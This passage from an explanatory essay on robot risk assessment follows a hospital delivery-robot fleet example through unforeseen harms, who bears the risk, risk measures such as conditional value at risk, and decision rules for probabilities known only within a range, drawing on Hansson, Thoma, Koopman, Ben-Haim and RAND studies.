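Some accidents come from hazards that are well known but neglected. In June 2026, *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it* (Ulanoff, 2026) discussed a film of a humanoid robot accidentally kicking a child in the chest. According to *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (Kowal, 2026), this happened during a martial-arts display in China and ended well. A robot that is kicking the air can hit anyone within reach, and factories have used fences against that kind of hazard for decades. Ulanoff wants robots kept away from people until they are "100 percent safe". No list of hazards could establish that, but keeping the audience a few metres from the robot would have prevented this accident.

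These cases made the news because they were strange or filmed, so they cannot show how often each kind of oversight occurs. Some would have happened even if the assessors had imagined more possible harms.

### An "other harms" row

If the list is incomplete, the hospital could add a row called "other harms" and give it a probability and a severity. This row is in effect the Bayesian's "something else". Adding it makes the list formally complete and is more honest than leaving it out, which sets the expected harm from all surprises at zero.

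The numbers for this new row are hard to choose. At 1 serious injury per million hours, the hospital expected to gain $700,000 a year. Suppose the unlisted harm is a disaster that kills ten people, which would cost $142 million at the transport department's value. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 a year, the row adds $142,000 to the expected annual cost and the robots are still worthwhile. If it is 1 in 200, the row adds $710,000 and cancels the whole benefit. The hospital can hardly have evidence for either figure over the other when it does not know what the disaster would be, so supporters and opponents of the robots could each pick the one that suits them.

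Incident records can help with part of this. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has yet seen. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If the hospital logs 400 incidents in the first year, and 8 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next incident will be something new is about

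8 ÷ 400 = 2%

A falling figure would be good evidence that staff will encounter fewer new kinds of incident, at least while the robots and the building stay the same. But the method estimates how often new kinds will occur, not how severe they will be. Most will be trivial, such as a robot getting stuck on a dropped blanket, and they provide little information about the serious ones.

The Bristol team's scheme has a similar catch-all category for background features that fit nowhere else. The team acknowledged that it gives assessors no positive guidance, but thought it would remind them to keep looking. The hospital's row can serve as the same reminder. It can also show how much unlisted harm the budget could absorb, which here is an average of $700,000 a year. It cannot make a doubtful case for deployment sound, and engineers cannot design a specific safeguard against "other".

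### Robots driven by general AI models

Some newer robots use general AI models, trained on huge amounts of text, images and video, to interpret what they see and decide what to do. Their accident record is too short to show whether using these models leads to more or fewer kinds of unforeseen harm, and there are reasons to expect either.

A general model can recognise many things that never appeared in the robot's own training. For example, it may recognise a person lying on the floor, or infer from a fire alarm that doorways must be kept clear. This partly achieves what Dogramadzi and colleagues hoped for in 2014, when they argued that listing every interaction by hand would become too expensive and that a dependable robot would have to identify new features of its surroundings for itself.

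The same model also lets the robot do more, which gives assessors more to consider. Suppose a delivery cart performs 5 tasks in a hospital where it might meet 300 kinds of thing. Assessors then have 1,500 combinations of task and thing to consider. If the robot can take spoken requests and perform 50 tasks, they have 15,000, not counting sequences of tasks or requests from confused patients. The robot may also fail in ways that a simple cart could not, for instance by misunderstanding a request and fetching the wrong medicine.

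A general model could well reduce the number of surprises from a cart that only makes deliveries, because the cart's recognition improves while its tasks stay few. If a robot accepts any reasonable request, new tasks will probably add surprises faster than better understanding removes them. The hospital can limit these surprises by having the supplier restrict the robot to named tasks, and by assessing each new task before allowing it.

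The hospital could also ask an AI model to help write the list. The model would probably suggest the fire door, and it would not become less thorough as the list grew longer. But if a similar model controls the robot, both may miss the same things, so the porter, the nurse and the fire officer should still walk the route.

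## Who bears the risk and whose attitude to risk counts

Suppose the hospital has found every harm that matters and knows that its fleet causes exactly 1 serious injury per million hours. The expected result is then a gain of $700,000 a year. Even with the probabilities settled, people can still reasonably disagree about whether to deploy. The hospital keeps the benefit, while a visitor who breaks a hip suffers most of the harm. The $700,000 is also an average of good and bad years, and some people have reason to care more about the bad ones.

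### Adding up gains and losses across people

Cost-benefit analysis weighs everyone's gains and losses together. Hansson (2010), in *Cost–Benefit Analysis*, points out that this both compares one person's gain with another's harm and assumes that a large enough gain cancels the harm. A visitor could agree that the hospital gains more than she loses and still object, because she gets none of the gain.

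The alternative is to weigh the risks and benefits separately for each person and accept the robots only if every person gains overall. According to Hansson, this approach has dominated mainstream economics since the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins showed that economists did not need to compare one person's welfare with another's.

The answer depends on whether the hospital draws up these balances before or after an accident. Suppose visitors suffer half of the fleet's injuries, or 0.1 a year, and the hospital has 400,000 visits a year. The risk is then 1 in 4 million per visit. At $1,500,000 per injury, a visitor's expected loss is about 38 cents, and she may well gain more than that if the robots make her relative's care quicker. Once a robot has hit her, she has clearly lost. But hardly any activity, including porters pushing beds, would pass a test applied after an accident, so the hospital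 has to apply it beforehand. Even then, the robots fail the test for some people. A courier who comes in 250 times a year bears an expected loss of about $94 a year and gets nothing in return.

One could instead say that the courier has a right not to be put at risk. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* notes that such rights seem to lose their force when the probability of harm is small enough, but that nobody has proposed a credible way to set that limit. A limit set without considering the benefits also seems implausible.

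A single total also leaves out how the risk is spread. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives the example of a harm that must fall on one of two people. Expected utility theory seems unable to distinguish between picking the victim and tossing a fair coin, though the coin seems fairer. Similarly, the hospital could send all its robots past one ward or rotate the routes. Even if the fleet causes 0.2 injuries a year either way, the patients on the one ward would have a fair complaint if every route passed them.

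Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests starting with three roles: people exposed to the risk, people who benefit and people who decide. One person can have several roles, and the analyst looks for combinations that are ethically problematic. For the hospital, the roles might be as follows.

| Group | Exposed | Benefits | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
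| Robot maker | No | Yes | Yes, on updates |
| Porters | Every shift | Lighter work, perhaps fewer jobs | No |
| Inpatients | For days or weeks | Quicker medicines | No |
| Couriers | Briefly, but often | No | No |

The couriers' position is the hardest to defend, and the maker's is the one most likely to encourage carelessness.

Hansson reports two replies from cost-benefit analysts. The first is that they can put a price on inequality and include it in the total. Hansson remarks that people cite such analyses to defend the method much more often than they carry them out, but the hospital's case is simple enough to try. If the hospital gives extra weight to visitors' injuries, the result stays positive until each one counts about 5.7 times as much as an injury to anyone else. Some extra weight is reasonable, since Hansson thinks it may be justified to pay more to protect people from risks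 they cannot avoid. Few people would go as high as 5.7, so at this accident rate the objection to summing is probably not enough to reject the robots.

The other reply is that a cost-benefit analysis covers only part of a decision, and that people should discuss fairness separately. This is more convincing, because the weight is itself a moral judgement and a total can hide it. A separate discussion also brings up remedies that people would miss if they looked only at the total. For example, the hospital could promise to pay the full $1,500,000 to anyone a robot injures, without requiring proof of fault. It would still expect to gain $700,000 a year and, as far as money can make up for a broken hip, the gain would no longer come at the injured person's expense.

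Adding up the harms and benefits to everyone also has an advantage, because the total includes people nobody can identify. After an accident everyone knows who the injured visitor is, but nobody can name the porters who avoided back injuries because of the robots. Hansson observes that societies spend much more to rescue known people, such as trapped miners, than to prevent the same number of deaths among people nobody can identify, and that this is hard to defend when the suffering is the same.

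### Consent and other factors in acceptable risk

Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, list several factors that help determine whether a robot's risk is acceptable. One is whether people consent to the risk. Second-hand smoke is more objectionable than smoking, even if the risk is smaller, because the passive smoker did not agree to it. Another is whether the consent is informed, meaning that people know what they are agreeing to. Other factors are whether the affected population is especially vulnerable, how serious and how probable the harm would be, and who decides what is acceptable.

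Lin and colleagues conclude that the morality of deploying military robots does not depend on informed consent, because the laws of war give civilians no right to know how much danger they are in. That conclusion does not apply to hospitals, where patients are more vulnerable than most people and many cannot leave. A corridor without robots would give patients more choice than a sign at the entrance, which would inform them about the robots but leave little choice to someone who needs a scan that morning.

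The porters' consent is also weaker than it looks. Lin and colleagues describe an October 2007 accident in which a semi-autonomous cannon killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14. They ask whether consent matters if soldiers generally cannot refuse an order. A porter can resign, but agreeing to work beside a robot to keep a job is not quite volunteering.

Lin and colleagues consider three standards for deciding whether a risk is unacceptable. Under the subjective standard, each individual decides. Under the reasonable-person standard, a risk is unacceptable if a fair, informed member of the community would think so. The objective standard requires evidence or expert testimony. They find only the objective standard plausible for military robots, partly because aversion to risk varies so much from person to person.

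The objective standard alone is not enough for a hospital. Experts can establish that a visitor's risk is 1 in 4 million per visit, but their expertise does not settle whether she should bear it for the hospital's benefit. The hospital could ask a panel of patients, porters and relatives who have seen the evidence. This approach would be close to the reasonable-person standard.

The objective standard also faces what Lin and colleagues call the first-generation problem: convincing evidence of a risk may not exist until some first group of people has suffered from it. They propose long, realistic testing away from people, in stages of increasing difficulty, with civilians involved only at the end. They would then accept robots whose mistakes are on average no worse than a typical soldier's. Such testing would find many faults in the hospital robot, but it could not measure how often patients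 step in front of it, and a clean record would have to cover 900,000 hours to support the break-even rate. The first patients would still provide part of the evidence, so the hospital should tell them this and begin where there are the fewest patients.

### When total harm falls but some people's risk rises

Robots might reduce total injuries and still make some people less safe. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He thinks the public would not accept this, and for good reason. In a less extreme example, wealthy passengers of driverless taxis face no risk while the risk to pedestrians triples. Pedestrian deaths numbered 7,522 in 2022, so total deaths would still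 fall by nearly half.

Koopman therefore rejects any single measure of safety, even a weighted one, because it lets a gain for one group outweigh a loss for another. He proposes minimum requirements, all of which a vehicle must meet. It must do no more harm overall than human drivers, add no substantial risk for any identifiable group, obey the rules of the road and have no known defect that would justify a recall. Once it meets them all, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

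An obvious objection to Koopman's argument is that refusing the cars in his first example would lead to 30,000 more deaths a year. He accepts in a footnote that his approach may save somewhat fewer lives at first. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe the opposing view, which they attribute to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, that any measurable fall in deaths is a reason to deploy sooner. People who would have died in ordinary crashes have as strong a claim to protection as the children, and they lose out if they are not counted because nobody knows who they are. Much of Koopman's case also concerns what the public will accept, which is not always what is right.

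A ban on raising any group's risk is also hard to apply. Suppose a fleet leaves the risk to each of 20 groups unchanged, and an analyst tests each group with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will wrongly appear worse off.

Still, engineers can usually reduce a pattern of harm without giving up the benefit. If all the victims are on school crossings, for example, the cars could slow down near schools. Koopman's requirements are better grounds for redesigning a car than for rejecting one that cannot be redesigned. The evidence so far is also less worrying than his examples. By Waymo's own figures, its taxis injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers would, so they do not seem to have shifted risk from passengers to pedestrians.

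The hospital could face a milder version. Suppose the robots' benefits include preventing 0.3 serious back injuries a year among porters, while the fleet's 0.2 injuries a year happen to patients and visitors. Total injuries fall by 0.1 a year, but the risk has moved from people whose work involves it to people who came in because they or their relatives were ill. Keeping the robots out of the busiest corridors during visiting hours might preserve most of the porters' gain and remove much of the new risk.

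### The average and the worst tenth of years

Even if one body bore every cost and received every benefit, it might not want to choose the option with the best average result. A decision-maker is risk neutral if she considers only the expected (average) result, and risk averse if she would accept a lower average to avoid bad outcomes. In Thoma's example, a risk-averse person takes a certain £100 over a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average.

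Expected utility theory can allow for this when the outcomes are sums of money. If the first £100 is worth more to her than the next £200, the certain £100 can have the higher expected utility. It is harder to allow for what Thoma calls pure risk aversion, in which a person is cautious even though every unit counts the same. A rescue centre might choose to save one person for certain over a 50% chance of saving three, while valuing all three lives equally. If utility measures how much good an outcome contains, a centre that maximises expected utility must take the gamble, since it saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma argues that the cautious choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

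If serious injuries in the hospital fleet occur independently and at a steady rate, the number per year follows a Poisson distribution. At an average of 0.2 a year, the hospital can expect the following.

| Injuries in the year | Chance | Hospital's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.9% | +$1,000,000 |
| 1 | 16.4% | −$500,000 |
| 2 | 1.6% | −$2,000,000 |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | −$3,500,000 or worse |

A cautious board could look at the worst tenth of years. These include all the years with two or more injuries, which make up about 1.75% of the total. The other 8.25% are years with one injury. The average across the worst tenth is about 1.187 injuries, so the average result is

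$1,000,000 − 1.187 × $1,500,000 ≈ −$780,000

This average over the worst cases is called conditional value at risk. The board chooses what share of cases to include. If it includes all of them, it gets the ordinary average of +$700,000. As the share shrinks, the measure approaches the worst possible case.

### Six axioms for a measure of risk

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask what a sensible measure of a robot's risk should look like. They imagine an agency that requires the owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs before it goes to work. The size of the deposit is the measure of risk. They assume that all costs are in money and propose six axioms:

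- **Monotonicity.** If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large.
- **Translation invariance.** A fixed extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
- **Positive homogeneity.** If every possible cost doubles, so does the deposit.
- **Subadditivity.** The deposit for two robots together is never more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly.
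- **Comonotone additivity.** If two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both equals the sum of their separate deposits.
- **Law invariance.** Two robots with the same probabilities of the same costs need the same deposit.

Some popular measures break these axioms. One adds the variance of the costs to their average. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely, and one way of controlling a robot has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in them, while another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first never has a higher cost than the second, but it scores 3.75 and the second scores 3.44, so a robot minimising this measure would choose the second. The first scores worse because its one lower cost raises the variance by more than it reduces the average.

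Another popular measure, value at risk, is only the loss at which the worst cases begin. For the worst tenth of the hospital's years, that loss is $500,000. It would still be $500,000 if every year with two injuries were instead a year with a hundred deaths. Conditional value at risk would change, because it averages all the losses beyond that threshold. In 2014, the committee that sets international banking standards replaced value at risk with the conditional version in its guidelines on market risk.

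The axioms do not determine how cautious the hospital should be, because conditional value at risk, expected cost and the worst case all satisfy all six. A risk-neutral agency would ask the hospital for no deposit, since it expects the fleet to make money. An agency that looked at the worst tenth of years would ask for $780,000. If an agency insisted on covering the worst case, no deposit would be large enough, because the Poisson distribution has no upper limit. Majumdar and Pavone note that a car required never to crash would have to stay in the garage.

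Two of the axioms are also doubtful for this decision. Majumdar and Pavone defend positive homogeneity by comparing it to a change of currency, but a loss that is really a hundred times larger could bankrupt the hospital, which may be more than a hundred times as bad. Law invariance means that a robot that injures porters needs the same deposit as one that injures patients if the costs are the same. That is sensible for an agency concerned with whether the owner can pay, but it leaves out who bears the risk.

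### For whom the robot acts

Thoma asks on whose behalf a robot makes its choices. It could act for an individual user, for whoever used to make the same choice, or for a designer or regulator who controls thousands of such choices at once. She calls this the moral proxy problem and argues that the answer affects how the robot should treat risk.

In one of Thoma's cases, a driverless car approaches a pedestrian who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 compared with 0.003. Thoma thinks many people would still stay in the lane to rule out killing two people, and that this is reasonable for one driver on one occasion.

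A regulator who must settle 100,000 such cases at once, however, can expect about 300 deaths from staying in the lane and about 200 from changing lanes, with only about a 0.7% chance that changing lanes kills more than 250. Caution in each case would almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. Similarly, over 100 independent emergencies at the rescue centre, the cautious policy saves 100 people, while the gamble saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

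The hospital's figures change in the same way when somebody pools many hospitals or many years.

| Who is looking | Expected result per hospital per year | Chance of an overall loss | Average over the worst tenth of cases, per hospital per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, one year | +$700,000 | 18% | −$780,000 |
| One hospital, ten years | +$700,000 | 0.5% | +$290,000 |
| 100 hospitals, one year | +$700,000 | Practically none | +$580,000 |

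Across 100 hospitals, the average is 20 injuries a year, rising to about 28 in the worst tenth of years. The hospitals together would lose money only if there were at least 67 injuries in a year. A regulator or a large hospital group therefore has good reason to be close to risk neutral about this money, while a small hospital that could not survive one bad year has reason to be cautious. Insurance can narrow this difference because the insurer pools the risk.

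All this assumes that injuries at different hospitals are independent. Koopman and Widen warn that vehicles with the same software can fail together, for instance when a power cut disables traffic lights. Suppose the hospital robots cause no injuries in 19 years out of 20, but in the other year a faulty update causes an average of 4 injuries at every hospital. The average is still 0.2 injuries per hospital per year, and the expected result is still +$700,000. But the average result over the worst tenth of years is now −$2,000,000 per hospital, whether there is one hospital or a hundred. Pooling no longer reduces the risk, much as the axiom of comonotone additivity implies for costs that rise and fall together. Releasing each update to a few hospitals first would restore some independence.

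Pooling also spreads only the financial losses. For the regulator, about 20 serious injuries a year are nearly certain, and each one still happens to one person. With its larger numbers, the regulator has reason to stop worrying about an unlucky year, but that doesn't explain why the risk should fall on the courier.

Thoma thinks both answers to the proxy problem have drawbacks. If robots act for their users, designers may have to build cautious machines that almost certainly lead to more deaths in total. If robots act for regulators or makers, users must live with choices they would not have made, and companies or governments gain control over decisions that individuals used to make. She also doubts that the two sides can simply share responsibility, because it seems unfair to blame a user for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cases.

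In the hospital, whose attitude to risk should count depends largely on who is at risk. A patient who has a robot to herself could reasonably choose how much risk it takes with her safety. In a shared corridor, one user's choice affects everyone else, so a common setting is easier to justify. When the number of injuries is what matters, the setting should be close to risk neutral, provided that failures are mostly independent and no group bears much more than its share of the risk.

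### Robots that calculate their own risks

*The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) proposes a home robot that would make these calculations as it works, to maximise its user's expected well-being. It would estimate the probable effects of each action on her health and choose the action with the highest expected utility. For example, it would mop the kitchen when she was least likely to walk across the wet floor. The first version would serve only one person, so it would not have to add up well-being across people.

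The robot would need a utility for each state of health. Cloos proposes a scale from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs, and suggests that a temperature of 104°F might score −800. That number has a surprising consequence. If *p* is a chance of death and the alternative is perfect health, the robot would be indifferent between the gamble and a certain fever when

*p* × (−1000) + (1 − *p*) × 1000 = −800

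*p* = 0.9

The robot would therefore accept almost a 90% chance of killing its user to spare her a high fever. Cloos gives −800 only as an illustration, and a careful designer would change it. But the robot's own calculations could not reveal the mistake, because they would use the same scale to evaluate every option.

Seward, Pace and Agate (2006), in *Safe and effective navigation of autonomous robots in hazardous environments*, tested a related idea on a simulated robot excavator that had to reach a target without toppling into a trench. At each step, the robot used fault trees to estimate the risk of each possible action. It then combined safety with progress towards the target:

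total value = *W* × safety value + (1 − *W*) × task value

The designers choose the weight *W*, which runs from 0 for a robot that ignores safety to 1 for a robot that ignores its task. With *W* at 0.1, the excavator failed to avoid the trench and toppled. In a test where its estimate of the ground's slope was very uncertain, higher values of *W* made it slower and more hesitant.

| Weight on safety (*W*) | Decisions only to stop and look | Decisions to move |
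|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 21 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 23 | 26 |

These simulations have one main hazard, so they are weak evidence of how safe a real excavator would be. They show that a robot can respond sensibly to its own uncertainty by observing more carefully when it is less certain. But choosing between a weight of 0.25 and 0.9 means deciding how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, and the robot has no way to decide that. In the hospital, the same kind of weight would determine how long a robot waits behind a patient on crutches before trying to pass. The supplier would probably set the weight at the factory, so the hospital should ask what it is and have patients and staff help decide whether to change it.

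## Decision rules for probabilities known only within a range

The hospital may never have a single accident rate to put into its calculation. Suppose its engineers can say only that the fleet will cause between 1 and 10 serious injuries per million hours. If *r* is the rate per million hours, the expected result for a year is

$1,000,000 − $300,000 × *r*

The expected value of deploying the robots is +$700,000 at the low end of the probability range and −$2,000,000 at the high end, compared with zero for refusing them. In *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Manski calls maximisation "ill defined" when no action is clearly best.

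One rule, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats every rate in the range as equally likely. The average rate is then 5.5 per million hours and the expected result is −$650,000, so the hospital should refuse. But the engineers could have described the same range as one injury every 100,000 to 1,000,000 hours. If every number of hours in that range is equally likely, the average rate is only about 2.6 per million and the expected result is about +$230,000, so the hospital should deploy. The recommendation changes even though the engineers know the same amount about the robots in both cases. Decision theorists have therefore proposed rules that use the range without first turning it into one number.

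### Maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule

| Option | Result at 1 per million | Result at 10 per million | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | +$700,000 | −$2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $700,000 |

Under **maximin**, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the hospital picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of deploying is −$2,000,000 and the worst result of refusing is zero, so it should refuse.

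Maximin does not depend on how likely the worst case is. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the rate is 10, and otherwise it is 1. The expected result of deploying is then about +$697,000, but under maximin the hospital should still refuse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Info-Gap Decision Theory (IG)*, also reports the criticism that worst cases are an unreliable basis for a decision because they are usually rare and therefore poorly understood. Maximin makes most sense for a hospital that could not survive the loss.

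The table also makes refusing look safer than it is. Refusing scores exactly zero because the hospital measures everything against its present arrangement. If pushing carts turns out to injure more porters than anyone thought, the table will show a larger benefit from deploying, and refusing will still score zero.

**Minimax regret**, which Leonard Savage proposed, counts missed benefits as well as losses. The regret of an option at a given rate is the gap between its result and the best result available at that rate. The rule selects the option with the smallest maximum regret. If the hospital refuses and the rate is 1 per million, it misses $700,000. If it deploys and the rate is 10, it is $2,000,000 worse off than if it had refused, so it should again refuse. If the upper rate falls to 5, the largest regret from deploying is $500,000, which is less than the $700,000 from refusing. The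 hospital should then deploy, although under maximin it should still refuse.

The hospital could also buy fewer robots. If benefits and injuries shrink in proportion to the fleet, the hospital would gain $182,000 from 13 robots at the low rate and lose $520,000 at the high one. The largest regret for this choice is $520,000, so with the original range of 1 to 10, the hospital should now deploy 13 robots rather than refuse.

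Because of this sensitivity to the list of options, adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose that, for the range of 1 to 5, where deploying beats refusing, the supplier also offers slow robots that would gain $250,000 at either rate. The slow robots have the smallest maximum regret, at $450,000, but adding them raises the maximum regret of deploying the ordinary robots to $750,000, while that of refusing stays at $700,000. If the supplier then ran out of slow robots, a board using its ranking of all three options would refuse the ordinary ones, which it would have bought if slow robots had never been offered. *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities*, a set of study notes, lists this as a breach of the mathematician John Milnor's axiom that adding an irrelevant option should not change the choice.

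The economist Leonid **Hurwicz** proposed a compromise between the best and worst cases. The decision-maker chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 for how optimistic to be, and scores each option as

α × best result + (1 − α) × worst result

Deploying scores above zero only if α is greater than 2,000,000 ÷ 2,700,000, or about 0.74. With α at 0, the rule becomes maximin. The board could not use accident records to find the right α, because α describes the board's own temperament. A board that already wants the robots can therefore choose an α of 0.8, and the rule will favour deploying them.

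### Expected utility over a set of probabilities

A person with imprecise probabilities has a set of probabilities for an event instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the set as a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The hospital's committee has one member for every rate between 1 and 10. Members who think the rate is below 3.3 want to deploy the robot, and those who think it is higher want to refuse.

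Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast three rules for such a committee in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Under all three, the decision-maker rejects an option if some other option has a higher expected utility for every member. If the committee has only one member, each rule is the same as maximising expected utility.

- **Maximality** permits any option unless every member prefers the same alternative to it.
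- **E-admissibility** permits an option only if at least one member thinks it is the best available.
- **Γ-maximin** requires the option whose lowest expected utility, across all the members, is highest.

Under both maximality and E-admissibility, the hospital may either deploy or refuse. The two rules can give different results when there are more than two options. Suppose the hospital could also run half the fleet, which would cost an extra $50,000 a year because it would have to keep two delivery systems going. The optimists, who are the members who believe in low rates, prefer the full fleet, and the pessimists prefer no fleet. E-admissibility excludes half a fleet because it is nobody's first choice. Maximality permits it because the optimists prefer it to no fleet and the pessimists prefer it to the full fleet.

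With this committee, Γ-maximin gives the same answer as maximin, but it can also use partial evidence about likelihood. Suppose the rate is either 1 or 10, and tests support a chance of between 5% and 20% that it is 10. The lowest expected result of deploying is then

0.8 × $700,000 − 0.2 × $2,000,000 = +$160,000

and the hospital should deploy. It could do so as long as the evidence kept the chance of a bad fleet below about 26%. This answers much of the complaint that maximin ignores likelihood, and the rule also fits the majority's choices in Ellsberg's urn.

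A common complaint about imprecise probabilities is that when they leave both options permissible, the decision-maker cannot choose. The encyclopedia's reply is that the theory is meant to represent options that people cannot rank. This gives a hospital board little help, and a small improvement to one option does not settle the choice. If the supplier cut its price by $100,000 a year, the pessimists would still refuse, and it would take a cut of more than $2,000,000 a year to persuade them all.

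The philosopher Adam Elga raised a more serious problem with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, yet someone who knows nothing about the coin's bias may seem free to refuse each bet and so miss that gain. Elga concluded that probabilities should be precise. Other philosophers have replied that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this.

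It helps to judge deployment together with any contracts that could accompany it. Suppose the maker offers to pay the hospital $1,300,000 for every serious injury, in return for $400,000 a year. With this warranty, the hospital's expected result is +$560,000 at the low rate and +$200,000 at the high one, so every member of the committee wants to deploy. A maker who believed in the low rate would expect to earn $140,000 a year from the deal, so refusing to offer it would suggest that the maker doubts that rate. But the warranty only transfers the loss to the maker, and at the high rate the robots would still injure two people a year. A regulator who included the maker's losses would still calculate an expected result of −$2,000,000.

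### Info-gap analysis

Maximin requires a worst case, and sometimes nobody can name a meaningful one. If the analyst considers everything physically possible, she will reject almost every option. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap analysis for this situation, and he explains it in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012). The analyst starts with her best estimate and the worst result she could accept, then works out how wrong the estimate can be before the result becomes unacceptable.

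Suppose the hospital's best estimate is 1 serious injury per million hours.

| Least acceptable result a year | Highest tolerable rate (per million hours) | Tolerable rate ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|
| +$700,000 | 1 | 1 |
| +$400,000 | 2 | 2 |
| $0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| −$500,000 | 5 | 5 |

The true rate can be up to 3.3 times the estimate if the hospital only needs to break even, but there is no room for error if it requires the predicted +$700,000. Ben-Haim therefore warns generally against choosing options by their predicted results, because any unfavourable error makes the outcome worse than predicted.

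Whether deploying the robot is a more robust choice than refusing it depends on what the hospital needs. If the hospital only needs to avoid a loss, refusing is more robust because it succeeds at any injury rate. If it needs to save $400,000 a year to keep a clinic open, refusing is certain to fail, while deploying succeeds as long as the true injury rate is no more than twice the estimate. Ben-Haim accepts that the better choice changes with the need, and thinks people should choose between a familiar method and a promising but uncertain one in this way.

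Moshe Sniedovich, the main critic of info-gap analysis, argues in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010) that it is a simple case of Wald's maximin. He also objects that it is local, because the analyst searches outwards from an estimate that may be badly wrong when uncertainty is severe. If the hospital's engineers had started from 3 per million instead of 1, the tolerable error would have been a factor of 1.1, although the robots and the break-even rate were the same.

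Ben-Haim answers that a large tolerable error justifies confidence in a decision even when the true value is far from the estimate, and that the analyst has to judge whether the error is large enough. The hospital's tolerable error, a factor of 3.3, is not large enough, because a guessed rate could easily be wrong by more than that, as the shared battery in the earlier fault tree showed. Info-gap analysis also adds little to the break-even rate when only one quantity is uncertain, since the break-even rate does not depend on the estimate. It is more useful when several quantities could be wrong at once.

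### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making, in which analysts use a computer model to find out where a plan would fail and then improve the plan. It has five steps:

1. The people affected agree on their aims, the options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run the model for each option in a large number of possible futures.
3. They look for the conditions that separate the futures in which an option fails from those in which it succeeds.
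4. They compare what each option gains and gives up under those conditions.
5. They redesign the options to deal with the failures, and test them again.

The hospital could try this on a small scale. Suppose the injury rate may be 1, 2, 5 or 10 per million hours, the benefit may be $2 or $5 an hour, and the price of an injury may be $690,000, $1,500,000 or $2,260,000. These values give 24 possible futures, and deploying at least breaks even in 10 of them.

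| Injury rate (per million hours) | Futures in which deploying pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 6 |
| 2 | 4 of 6 |
| 5 | 1 of 6 |
| 10 | 0 of 6 |

Adding more futures with high rates would lower the 10 out of 24, so it is not a probability. The pattern across the futures is more useful, because it shows that no combination of the other two quantities makes a fleet with a rate of 10 acceptable. The hospital should therefore redesign the plan to limit the damage from a high rate.

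One redesign is to pause the fleet for the rest of the year after its first serious injury, as suggested earlier. With the original benefit and injury price, the expected result for the first year would then range from +$634,000 to −$865,000. The hospital would give up about $66,000 if the robots are good and avoid more than half the loss if they are bad. The simpler rules would not have led to this redesign, because they only compare options already proposed.

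RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) also uses 500 simulated futures to compare allowing self-driving cars on sale when they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The futures differ, for example, in how quickly people buy the cars and how quickly the cars improve. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), introducing the cars earlier saves more lives in the long term in every future, and in the short term in most. In one comparison, cars that go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer save 1.1 million lives by 2070, while nearly perfect cars that go on sale in 2040 save 580,000.

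Agreement across 500 futures supports a policy only if they include the ones in which it could fail. All three policies start with cars that are already safer than human drivers, whereas the hospital does not know whether its robots are above or below the break-even rate. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has reached a given level of safety. In the documentation for the *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves explain that the model calculates the consequences of the user's assumptions and does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. Kalra thought the best time to introduce the cars was probably somewhere between the two extremes, because a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and said that this had not influenced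 the work.

Park and Villalobos recommend related methods to cities in Governing's *Reining in the Risks of Robotaxis*. People who disagree about whether driverless taxis are safe might still agree on which warning signs to watch, such as crashes per mile compared with Uber's or Lyft's. Without such data, Park and Villalobos suggest tracking substitutes such as the number of vehicles and traffic density. These substitutes indicate how many people a dangerous fleet could hurt, but they can't be used to tell whether a fleet is dangerous.

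### Where the limits come from

All the results for the range of 1 to 10 depend on someone's choice of those two limits. The following results keep the lower limit at 1 and vary the upper one.

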